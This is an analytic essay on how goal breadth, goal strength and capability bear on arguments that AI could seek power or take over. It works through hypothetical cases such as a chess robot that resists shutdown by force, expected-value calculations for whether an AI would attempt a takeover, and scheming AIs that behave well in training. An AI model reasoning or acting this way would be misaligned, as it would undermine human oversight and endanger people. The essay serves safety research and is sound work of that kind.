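# Goal Breadth, Goal Strength and Capability in Arguments about AI Motivation

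## What are the three properties, and why separate them?

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe usually depend on claims about what AI systems would be motivated to do. The worry is that some systems will pursue goals that conflict with human interests and will seek power over people to achieve them. Whether a system would do this depends on its goal breadth (how widely its goals range), its goal strength (how hard it pursues them) and its capability (how much it can do). Words such as "agentic" and "goal-directed" often cover all three, but a system can have a great deal of one and very little of another.

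A chess program whose only goal is to win the game on the board could play far better than any human. Once the game ended, though, more computers, money or another year of running would do nothing for its goal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) makes the same point about a human player. Someone who mostly wants to win the timed game they are playing should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

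In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a chess robot with a larger goal, to win as many games as possible against good players. Money, computing power and its own survival would all help it do this. Omohundro argued that the robot would break into computers, rob banks and kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it. The robot could be exactly as good at chess as the program in the last paragraph.

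Omohundro's robot also needs abilities that no chess program has. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to step outside the game. This seems right about ordinary chess programs. But the objection concerns what the program can represent, which is separate from how many games its goal covers. The robot needs both a goal that covers many games and a model of the world that includes plugs and roboticists.

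### The basic case for catastrophe

Grace sets out the basic case in three steps, in order to list the gaps in it:

1. If developers build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. The systems will prevail, and the future will go their way, whether they destroy humanity quickly or accumulate control over time.

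Writers often call the event in step 3 a takeover, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

Capability is part of the argument from the start, because the argument concerns systems more able than any human, and step 3 depends mainly on it. Strength enters in step 1 with the word "goal-directed". Grace imagines a spectrum that begins with a thermostat and ends with a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Both push towards the same temperature, but the argument depends on systems being nearer the mining empire end. Breadth matters most in step 2. A goal that differs from human goals threatens everyone only if it gives the system a reason to control much of the world, which a goal about one chess game does not.

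Other versions of the case bring in breadth at different points. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with the premise that humans will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from a weaker premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument has six premises: that it will become feasible to build powerful planning systems by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to do so, that systems which avoid seeking power will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones which seek it, that some deployed systems will seek power in damaging ways, that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The systems he has in mind make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives,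 but he expressly does not assume that the objectives are long-term or the same in all circumstances. A sceptic about long-term goals would therefore dispute the first premise of the 80,000 Hours argument, but could accept Carlsmith's first premise and dispute a later one.

### Goals, expected utility and instrumental convergence

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a driver who must refuel the car to reach another city. Reaching the city is the final goal (or nearer to one), and refuelling is an instrumental goal.

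Much of the literature describes goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. A quiet move that wins 10% of the time and otherwise draws has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A sharp attack that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, so the player attacks.

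Omohundro (2009) gave a common reason for expecting advanced AI to resemble such a maximiser in *AGI-08 Talk*. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, wasting time and energy, and a system that can redesign itself has an incentive to remove flaws of this kind. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, that critics have challenged the step from avoiding such losses to maximising expected utility. Even if the step holds, it doesn't determine how broad the system's goals are, because a utility function over the result of one game is as consistent as one over all the games anyone will ever play.

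Instrumental convergence is the thesis that power, resources and survival are useful for a wide range of final goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve and protect themselves, to guard their utility functions against modification, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and standard form. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology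 and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them averts trouble that would get in the way of most of their other aims.

Bales and colleagues illustrate the thesis with an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. The system could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs, even though money has nothing to do with mathematics. They also note that such assets are less helpful for the goal of doing nothing, which is an exception to the thesis.

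Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would be useful to it, and this inference depends on all three properties. The goal has to be broad enough for extra resources or time to help. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, for example, starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future. The agent also has to notice the opportunity and be able to take it without sacrificing too much. Bostrom allows that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find it not worth the effort. Finally, the agent has to care enough about its goal to act on the opportunity. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo combined these conditions, writing that the thesis implies dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large-scale enough to benefit from instrumental goals, and which identify those instrumental goals and pursue them even when that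 leads to extreme outcomes.

### Breadth, strength and capability

Goal breadth can be situational or about outcomes, and the two can differ widely in the same system. Situational breadth is the range of circumstances in which a goal guides what the system does. Outcome breadth is how much of the world, how much of the future and how large a quantity the goal is about. A chatbot that stays polite in every conversation has a goal with great situational breadth but little outcome breadth, since the goal concerns almost nothing beyond the chatbot's next sentence. Someone who dreams of settling other star systems, but thinks about it only one evening a week, has a goal with great outcome breadth but little situational breadth.

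An open-ended goal has no limit in time, space or amount, so more resources always help achieve it. A satiable goal is one that limited resources can meet fully or almost fully. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that calculates the decimals of pi indefinitely, which is an open-ended goal, and another that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, which looks satiable, at least if a single count is enough.

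Goal strength is how much effort and resources a system will put into a goal, and how far it will sacrifice other concerns for it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the effort part in language models, the systems behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and treat it as separate from success at the task. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will build a worse tower than its rivals, but it can still be fully goal-directed if it does its best with the skill it has. For the same reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that fails consistently may lack the capability rather than the goal.

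Capability is what a system could bring about if it tried, given its skills, resources and access. A model has more capability with an internet connection and a bank account than without them. The argument for catastrophe depends on abilities that help a system gain power, and skill at chess helps very little. Carlsmith's threshold is outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Bales and colleagues suggest the word "supercapability" instead of "superintelligence", because the argument does not require consciousness, humanlike desires or any single faculty of general intelligence.

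Bostrom's well-known orthogonality thesis separates capability from goals. It holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely developers are to produce them.

The ratings below are rough, and they use "goal" loosely for the simpler machines.

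| System | Situational breadth | Outcome breadth | Strength | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program whose goal is the present game | Low | Low | Unclear | High at chess, otherwise low |
| Simple chatbot that is polite in every conversation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Script that retries a failed download for ever | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Person who hopes for world peace and never acts on it | Low | High | Low | Low |
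| Prisoner on hunger strike over one prison rule | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Gifted surgeon who wants today's operation to go well, but not at the price of a late evening | Low | Low | Low | High |

The strength of the chess program's goal is hard to rate because the program has no other goals that winning could override. It will sacrifice a queen, but this isn't evidence of a strong goal, because the queen is only a means to winning.

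Some arithmetic on Omohundro's robot shows why the distinctions matter. Suppose the robot expects to win 600 more games if it keeps running, and none if its owners switch it off tonight. If its utility is the number of games it ever wins, the switch costs it 600. If its utility depends only on a game that finishes this afternoon, the switch costs it nothing. Now restore the broad goal, and add a term that counts injuring a person as a loss of 1,000 games. Resisting by force would gain 600 and lose 1,000, so the robot lets the owners proceed. Or drop that term, and suppose the robot has one chance in a thousand of stopping them. Its expected gain from a struggle is then 0.6 of a game, and quite a small cost of trying would outweigh it. A change in breadth, in strength or in capability is enough, by itself, to remove the reason to resist, and the robot's chess is equally good throughout. (Carlsmith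 later built a fuller framework for decisions of this kind, which also counts how attractive the peaceful options are.)

The properties do interact. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. If self-replicating probes let it collect resources from other star systems with very little effort, it would still have a reason to do so, because those resources would help it calculate better uses for the planet and defend the planet. Great capability can therefore give a system with a spatially limited goal some of the same incentives as a system with an unlimited one.

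### Ngo's six traits of agency

Ngo, also in 2020, made an early attempt to divide agency into components. He was dissatisfied with definitions based on utility functions because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so such a definition predicts very little. He proposed instead that goal-directed agency consists of six traits, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A system might score very high on some traits and very low on others.

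Scale is Ngo's version of outcome breadth. A system has scale if its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods. Such effects only need to change its current choices sometimes, so a system could have scale and still care mostly about the near future.

Flexibility, the ability to adapt plans as circumstances change, comes closest to situational breadth, because an agent that can only repeat an old pattern will stop serving its goal in new situations. Flexibility is also partly a skill. Ngo thought that inflexible agents might arise where one good initial plan is usually enough.

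Coherence means that the whole system works towards the single plan it judges best. People lack it when their impulses conflict with their considered aims, and a group of AI systems could lack it when its members have different goals. Coherence contributes to strength, because a divided system devotes less of its effort to any one goal. But a perfectly coherent agent might still have a mild preference that it abandons as soon as pursuing it requires a sacrifice.

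Planning, in Ngo's sense, means considering a wide range of courses of action, including long ones. This is mostly a matter of capability, but a system might have the ability and seldom use it, or its training might limit it to certain kinds of plans, such as ways to split a question into smaller questions.

Consequentialism and self-awareness do not fit neatly under any of the three properties. A consequentialist agent, as Ngo uses the term, chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. This is partly related to strength, because an agent that also follows rules will refuse to make certain sacrifices for a result. But an agent can also be strongly committed to a rule, like a pacifist who would die before picking up a rifle. So consequentialism seems to describe what kind of goal an agent has more than how strongly the agent holds it.

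Self-awareness is the understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. Ngo suggested that a system trained on abstract, third-person data might develop a sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the system itself. Such a system could be excellent at physics but unable to reason that someone might switch it off. Self-awareness therefore looks like a precondition for instrumental reasoning about survival, and even very broad goals, very strong goals or great general skill would not replace it. Carlsmith sets a similar but more demanding condition called "strategic awareness", which requires the models a system plans with to represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a planner in Carlsmith's sense but lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board.

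Ngo applied the list to ordinary machines too. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator that reroutes drivers around congestion is somewhat consequentialist and has at most a little of the other traits. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) have since proposed a shorter list of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They use it to draw up "agentic profiles" for systems ranging from narrow assistants to highly autonomous general-purpose ones. Efficacy is similar to capability, but none of the four properties clearly corresponds to goal strength.

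Neither list determines what an agent's goal is. Ngo pointed out that a highly agentic AI might never try to gain influence if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans, and that an AI with few of the six traits might still seek power if it valued power for its own sake.

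## What makes a goal broad?

### Situational breadth

Situational breadth is hard to observe in ordinary use, because a system that pursues a goal and one that merely has useful habits can behave the same way as long as nothing changes. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as a rule to move north whenever its body is in the hallway. This machine might tidy a house reliably, but Grace would not expect it to discover strange new ways of tidying. Nor would she expect it to keep tidying in circumstances its rules do not cover, and it might walk into a wall in a house with the hallway on the other side.

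A goal that the designers did not want can also carry over into new circumstances. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for certain results and strengthens the behaviour that led to them. In one game, the agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest required one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

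In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The researchers say it had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This had worked well in training because chests were plentiful and keys were hard to find. The researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

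The agent's goal had modest situational breadth. It guided behaviour in mazes with a mix of objects that was new to the agent, but these mazes differed from the training mazes only in how many keys and chests they held. The goal's outcome breadth was tiny because it concerned the keys in one maze during one game, so extra resources would have been as useless to the agent as to the chess program.

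Langosco and colleagues also tried to separate transferred goals from memorised habits mathematically. They simulated systems that had to reach a target square on a small grid, then moved the target or the starting point. One system kept going to the target's old position. Another had memorised a route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. For each path, the researchers calculated how likely it would be if the system were heading for some square, and how likely if it were following an arbitrary rule. This gave a 99.99% probability that the first system was goal-directed and about 7% that the second was. However, the method requires a list of possible goals with a starting probability for each, which the researchers concede is hard to draw up outside toy settings.

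Some tests reveal an agent's goal much better than others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reuses the keys-and-chests game, compares the intended goal with one that rewards keys as well as chests. The two goals lead to roughly the same behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but the second goal leads to long detours in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. Someone who watched an agent only in the first kind of maze could not easily tell which goal it had.

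The variety of the training also affects which goal carries over. In another game, Langosco and colleagues placed a coin at the right end of every training level. The agent learned to run to the right, and it generally ignored the coin when they moved it elsewhere. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin.

After OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions in English, it also followed instructions in French. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, take this as a sign that the model had learned some general representation of obedience. A goal of following instructions can have very high situational breadth, but its outcome breadth depends on the instruction. It is close to zero for a request to translate a menu and enormous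 for a request to end world hunger.

Some critics doubt that advanced AI will have goals with great situational breadth. They argue that an AI's behaviour might come from many competing rules of thumb, each of which operates only in certain contexts. On this view, reinforcement learning teaches a system which actions lead to reward in which states, and no single goal governs all of its behaviour. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses this objection and gives two replies. The first is that planning is such a flexible way to solve problems that very capable systems will be able to plan, and a system that plans can recognise that power is useful. The second is that rules of thumb could produce dangerous power-seeking even without planning, because training selects them for being useful.

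The first reply seems stronger. Training can select a rule of thumb only for its results in training, where no system repeatedly succeeds at seizing a power grid. A system with only habits might learn to hoard the resources it encountered there, like the agent with its keys, but seizing a power grid for the first time seems to require a goal that guides the system in situations its habits don't cover.

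### Broadly-scoped goals

Ngo and colleagues use the term "broadly-scoped goals" for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. The first two are kinds of outcome breadth, and the last two are kinds of situational breadth. In a note they add further cases, including goals that still apply when they conflict sharply with other goals, a property closer to goal strength. An AI such as the chatbot that is always polite could therefore have a broadly-scoped goal in their sense but no use for more power.

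Ngo and colleagues group these things together because a goal may grow in outcome breadth as it spreads to new situations. Humans evolved, and grow up, seeking the approval of the people around them. Given the chance, many seek the approval of millions of strangers or of later generations, using methods such as social media that did not exist when the desire evolved. They suggest that an AI trained to follow instructions might likewise follow instructions that involve longer periods or more ambitious behaviour than anything in its training. This is a claim about how goals might develop, but a goal can also spread to new situations without growing in outcome breadth, as in the case of the keys-and-chests agent.

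### Space, time and amount

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define open-ended goals using only two of the three axes of outcome breadth, space and time. In their example, "maximize pleasure" is open-ended because it has no restriction in space or time, while "have fun tonight" is closed-ended. The third axis, amount, also matters, although their example includes it only implicitly, through the word "maximize". The goal of ensuring that at least one copy of a certain poem always exists has no limit in space or time, but a few well-protected copies would almost fully satisfy it.

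They use the distinction to answer an objection by Sharadin, who argued in 2024 that extreme amounts of power do not generally promote a goal any better than moderate amounts do. They reply that extreme amounts would promote many open-ended goals better, and that developers have strong incentives to build AI with such goals. Sharadin's point still largely holds for closed-ended goals, so the reply depends heavily on whether developers do have those incentives. A company might well want an AI that pursues profit year after year, but it is less obvious that the company would want one that pursues profit without any limit.

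Time has received the most attention of the three axes. In *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) imagines an AI that cares about getting gold coins over the next six months. If it could not escape human control or take over for at least a year, it would have no reason to work towards either, because the benefits would come too late. In his later framework for takeover decisions, Carlsmith calls the missing condition an adequate temporal horizon, which means that the AI must care about consequences far enough ahead for it to take over and then use the power it has gained.

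Whether an AI's goals extend far enough into the future to motivate a takeover depends on how fast the AI could act. A six-month horizon is too short if a takeover would take a year, but ample if it would take a week. Carlsmith also notes that if AI progress is very fast, the opportunity to take over might arrive soon enough to matter to fairly impatient systems.

Grace goes further and argues that danger requires long-term goals. A system that maximises a utility function has an incentive to alter the universe drastically only if the function gives enough weight to very distant outcomes relative to near ones. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so Grace suspects that the economic incentive to train AI systems with very long-term goals may be limited. She is also unsure whether training on fairly short-term goals would produce long-term ones by accident.

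Her argument is convincing about remaking the universe, which would take an extremely long time, but less convincing about a takeover on Earth. An AI's horizon only needs to be longer than the time a takeover would take. If an AI could gain control of human institutions in three years, a five-year profit target would give it a long enough horizon, and five-year targets are ordinary in business.

Carlsmith observes that people discussing AI risk sometimes treat AI systems as "temporally impartial", meaning that they give no weight to when something happens and would give up a lot to control distant galaxies that take millions of years to reach. Such goals might be simpler in a sense, because they need no rule for discounting the future, and training may favour simple goals. Carlsmith finds these considerations fairly weak. Developers do have incentives to train AI to plan over fairly long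 periods, but an AI that maximises profit in a year is very different from one that maximises profit over all time.

An AI that runs only briefly can still have a goal with a long horizon. Ngo and colleagues point out that such an AI could reason about later events and could start new copies of itself that share its goal, much as people who live for decades pursue projects that last for centuries. A goal about a short period can also have a long horizon if it depends on what later happens to a record of that period. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that cares about its reward for a short stretch of training, but whose goal requires that nobody ever edit the stored number. Protecting that number could give the AI a use for power indefinitely.

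One axis of breadth is the amount a goal calls for. Carlsmith contrasts an AI told to maximise the total number of paperclips across all time and space with one told to make between three and five paperclips before 5 pm today. The second AI can achieve more than 99% of its goal without any destructive grab for power. He calls a goal "ambitious" to the extent that it benefits from very large amounts of power, and he thinks ambition is closely connected to time horizon, because power can achieve less in a short time.

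How much of something an AI wants can matter a great deal when a takeover is unlikely to succeed. Suppose, following one of Carlsmith's examples, that an AI could make a dozen paperclips now, or 10⁷⁰ if it escaped and took part in a successful takeover. If it values every paperclip equally and has a one-in-a-million chance of success, attempting the takeover is worth 10⁶⁴ paperclips in expectation, far more than the dozen it could make now. If it only wants at least one paperclip to exist, it can make one now, and the small chance of a successful takeover adds almost nothing.

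However, if the AI can't get any paperclips in its present situation, gaining power later may be its best option even though it wants only one. So a modest goal makes power unattractive only if the AI can achieve the goal, or most of it, without power.

Many useful goals are hard to place on this axis. Carlsmith asks whether "cure cancer" would create an appetite for power and resources, and leaves the question open. The goal seems to have an end point, after which more laboratories would add little. But medicine is very far from that point, and until it gets there the AI could use almost any amount of money, computing power and cooperation from patients. A satiable goal can therefore create a large but limited demand for resources that lasts a long time.

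### An AI that raises a shop's sales

Suppose the owner of a hardware shop tells an AI to raise sales. The AI could form quite different goals from this instruction, depending on where it sets the limits.

| The AI's goal | Broad in | What power would be worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise this shop's sales by 5% this month | None of the three | Very little beyond a budget for leaflets |
| Raise sales by 5% this month in every shop in the country | Space | A great deal if it came within days, and nothing after the month ends |
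| Keep this shop's sales 5% above last year's for ever | Time | Lasting protection from rivals, the landlord and anyone who might switch off the AI |
| Sell as much as possible in this shop this month | Amount | As much as it could turn into sales before the month ends, for example by paying people to shop |
| Sell as much as possible, everywhere, for ever | Space, time and amount | More would always help |

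In the third case, the AI would need only modest resources in a normal year. But over a long enough period, almost anything might threaten the shop, including a recession, a new motorway or a war, so the AI would have some use for power over all of them. Although the goal concerns a single building, protecting it could involve acting well beyond it, as with Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet.

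Some invented figures show how the axes interact. Suppose the AI's ordinary work, such as improving displays and advertising, adds 100 sales a month. It could instead stop that work for a year to gain control of the region's wholesalers. It would then resume its ordinary work, and its control of the wholesalers would add another 300 sales a month, 10 in its own shop and 290 in other shops.

If the AI wants as many sales as possible in all the shops, the scheme costs it 1,200 sales in the first year and gains 300 a month after that. It breaks even after 16 months, and after ten years the AI is ahead by 31,200 sales. Now vary one limit at a time:

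- **Time.** If only the first year counts, the scheme loses 1,200 sales and gains nothing.
- **Space.** If only the AI's own shop counts, the scheme gains 10 sales a month after the first year. Over ten years this comes to 1,080, which is still 120 short of the cost.
- **Amount.** If the AI wants 1,000 extra sales within ten years and no more, its ordinary work will get there in ten months, so the scheme adds nothing.

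Breadth on one axis can partly make up for narrowness on another. If the goal covers only the AI's own shop but has no deadline, the scheme breaks even after eleven years and is profitable from then on.

The result also depends on the AI having to choose between the scheme and its ordinary work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a sufficiently capable AI could often do both. An AI with a more effective means to its goal might still seek power as a second one, just as people who need water above all still look after their health in other ways. If the AI could run the scheme without neglecting the shop, it would lose nothing by doing so, and even the 10 extra sales a month would be a reason to go ahead. With a broader goal, power can be worth seeking even when the AI has to give up more to get it.

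### Does a limited goal stay limited?

The first goal in the table seems very safe because it is limited in space, time and amount, but a well-known problem arises if the AI maximises the probability of success. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the problem with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop.

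Suppose that the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of any plan is the probability that it meets this condition. After the first few buckets, the probability might be 0.99 rather than 1, because the broomstick's cameras or memory could be faulty. Two more buckets might raise it to 0.999 and then 0.9999. It never reaches exactly 1, so an expected-utility maximiser always prefers a plan with slightly more effort, up to the most effort it can make. A goal can therefore be limited in space, time and amount and still leave some use for ever more resources.

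Ngo and colleagues attribute a more general version of this argument to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expects agents to come closer to maximising expected utility as they become more intelligent. He holds that this is inconsistent with goals of restricted scope, because such agents would make larger and larger plans to raise the probability of success. Ngo and colleagues therefore count sensitivity to small probabilities as another way for a goal to be broadly-scoped.

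But the benefit of extra certainty is very small, as Carlsmith emphasises, and even a slight downside can outweigh it. Suppose the shop's AI has a 99% chance of meeting its monthly target, and seizing control of the town would raise this to 99.99%. If the attempt carries a 2% risk that someone shuts the AI down before it meets the target, its chance of success falls to about 98%, so it does better by leaving the town alone. Carlsmith thinks stories like Bostrom's, in which an AI takes over the galaxy to re-check a single paperclip, make most sense if the AI faces no obstacles or trade-offs. The wish for certainty therefore makes a limited goal dangerous mainly in a system capable enough to take power with very little difficulty or risk.

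A deadline should also help. Checking the cauldron again does not make it any fuller, and is useful only while the broomstick can still correct a mistake. With a deadline of 1 pm, a broomstick that knows the time has no reason to continue after that. It might keep pouring in case its clock is wrong and it is still 12:59, but this is the same problem with a smaller probability, and the same reply applies.

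Yudkowsky responded by looking for goals that also limit effort. The Arbital entry defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, and neither is the broomstick's goal as long as the broomstick maximises. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) contrasts an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out short-term goals set by its users with one that engages in its own long-term planning and open-ended operations. His example is an AI that can paint all cars pink without turning everything within its future reach into pink cars.

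One way to limit an AI's effort is to change how it chooses between plans. An expected-utility satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one that gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron. It can find such a plan, carry it out and stop, because adding more buckets would not make the plan more acceptable. This removes the pressure to keep improving on a good result without changing the content of the goal, which still concerns one cauldron before 1 pm.

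The Arbital entry lists several gaps in this solution. The rule permits flooding the workshop, though it doesn't require it, because flooding also gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron. It also permits destroying the world after 1 pm. Finally, an AI with a limited overall goal might contain a part that works without limit, such as a process that improves the AI's use of memory as far as possible.

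Yudkowsky suggests in *Limited AGI* that an AI that carries out only limited activities may also need only limited material and cognitive powers, so designers could restrict its capability as well as its goals. He warns that this would be difficult, because gaining more of both kinds of power is useful in so many parts of so many tasks that designers would presumably have to keep removing the AI's incentive to do so.

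## What makes pursuit of a goal strong, and can strength be measured apart from capability?

The broomstick in Yudkowsky's story has a goal about only one cauldron, but it floods the workshop because it pursues that goal so strongly. Its pursuit is strong in at least three ways: it gives no weight to anything else in the workshop, it fetches far more water than the job needs, and it never gives up the goal. Stories about dangerous machines usually combine all three, but real systems don't have to, and a good test of one can be almost useless for measuring another.

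### Weight, effort and consistency

The weight of a goal is how much of its other concerns a system would sacrifice to achieve it. Effort is how much work, time and money the system puts in, including whether it tries again after a setback. Consistency is whether the goal keeps guiding the system over time and despite distractions.

A student who revises for twelve hours a day but would never cheat puts great effort into passing an exam, yet passing has less weight for her than honesty. A father who would sell his house to cure his daughter's illness may be doing nothing this year because no treatment exists, so his goal has enormous weight but produces no effort. Someone who starts learning Finnish with great energy every January and gives up every February makes an effort without much consistency.

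Consistency is hard to separate from capability. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) lists "goal stability" among four capabilities of a working AI agent. An agent lacks it when a local obstacle or a complicated subgoal displaces a larger goal that it understood correctly at the start. For example, an agent that sets out to repair a booking website might spend the whole session on an error message from its own testing software. It may have lost track of the repair, or it may have been pursuing it only weakly. A rough way to tell is to remind the agent of the goal. If it returns to the website at once and stays there, it had probably just lost track, although the reminder could also work as a new instruction.

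*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates how stable a system's goal is. The rating covers how the system handles ambiguous situations and deliberate attempts to redirect it, and whether its actions stay consistent from one turn to the next. Here too, a system may rate highly for resisting redirection because it holds its goal firmly, or just because it is good at recognising tricks.

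### Multiplying a utility function by 1,000

The size of the number that a utility function assigns to an outcome does not measure how strongly the agent wants it. Arbital's *Utility function* illustrates this with an agent that assigns a utility of 8 to chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to none. The agent prefers a 70% chance of chocolate, worth 5.6, to guaranteed vanilla, worth 5, but prefers guaranteed vanilla to a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 4. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 turns these values into 5,600, 5,000 and 4,000, which are in the same order, so the agent makes the same choices.

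This is true of every decision an expected-utility maximiser could face. Suppose a new utility function V multiplies the old one, U, by a positive number *k* and adds a constant *c*. Because the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1,

EU_V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × (*k* × U(*o*) + *c*) = *k* × EU_U(*a*) + *c*

The action with the highest expected utility under U therefore also has the highest under V.

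Changing the utility of one thing relative to another does affect behaviour. In the earlier example, Omohundro's chess robot counted injuring a person as a loss of 1,000 games, so it would not use force to gain 600. Multiplying the whole utility function by 1,000 would not change this decision, but multiplying only the value of games would make the 600 games worth 600,000, against a loss of 1,000 for the injury, and the robot would use force. The weight of a goal is thus a rate of exchange between that goal and something else. Arbital describes utility as a measure of how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to the other things it pursues.

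A maximiser with only one goal has no such rate of exchange. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if a picture in a hallway hangs straight at noon tomorrow and 0 if it does not. If demolishing the rest of the house would raise the chance of success from 98% to 99%, the AI will demolish it. It would do the same if a straight picture were worth only a millionth of a point. The AI will give up anything else for its goal, because nothing else has any value to it. It would leave the house standing only if demolition were too likely to knock the picture crooked.

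The AI's apparent obsession with the picture is mostly an absence of other concerns, and even a weak second concern can change what it does. If the AI also counts damage to the house as a loss of 0.1, that outweighs the 0.01 it gains from demolition, so it leaves the house alone. A constraint that rules out demolition whatever the benefit has the same effect, without assigning a value to the damage.

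When an agent chooses with some randomness, its behavior depends on how large its utilities are relative to that randomness. Researchers often model such an agent by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) applies this model to a mouse that gets a utility of 1 if it finds cheese and −1 if it does not. With β at 1, the model predicts that the mouse will head for the cheese about 88% of the time. Doubling the utilities raises this to about 98%, but halving β at the same time would bring it back to 88%.

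MacDermott and colleagues therefore built a measure that rescaling doesn't affect. They choose the value of β that best fits the mouse's behaviour, then calculate how much better the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking cheese predicts its moves than a coin toss does. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes the right way scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be chance.

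### Separating effort from skill

The same measure would give a mouse with a blocked nose a low score even if it were trying as hard as it could. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind worked on the mouse paper and then led the 2025 study of language models, which criticises such measures for ignoring differences in capability. Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what the same model could have achieved:

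Goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return from full use of capability − random return)

The return is the model's average result, such as the height of its towers. The random return is the average result of choosing actions at random. A score of 1 means the model uses its relevant capabilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of five blocks, without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. Blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and both models average 16 cm. Separate tests of measuring skill show that the first model could have averaged 17 cm by measuring as well as it can. The second model measures badly and could not have averaged more than 16 cm.

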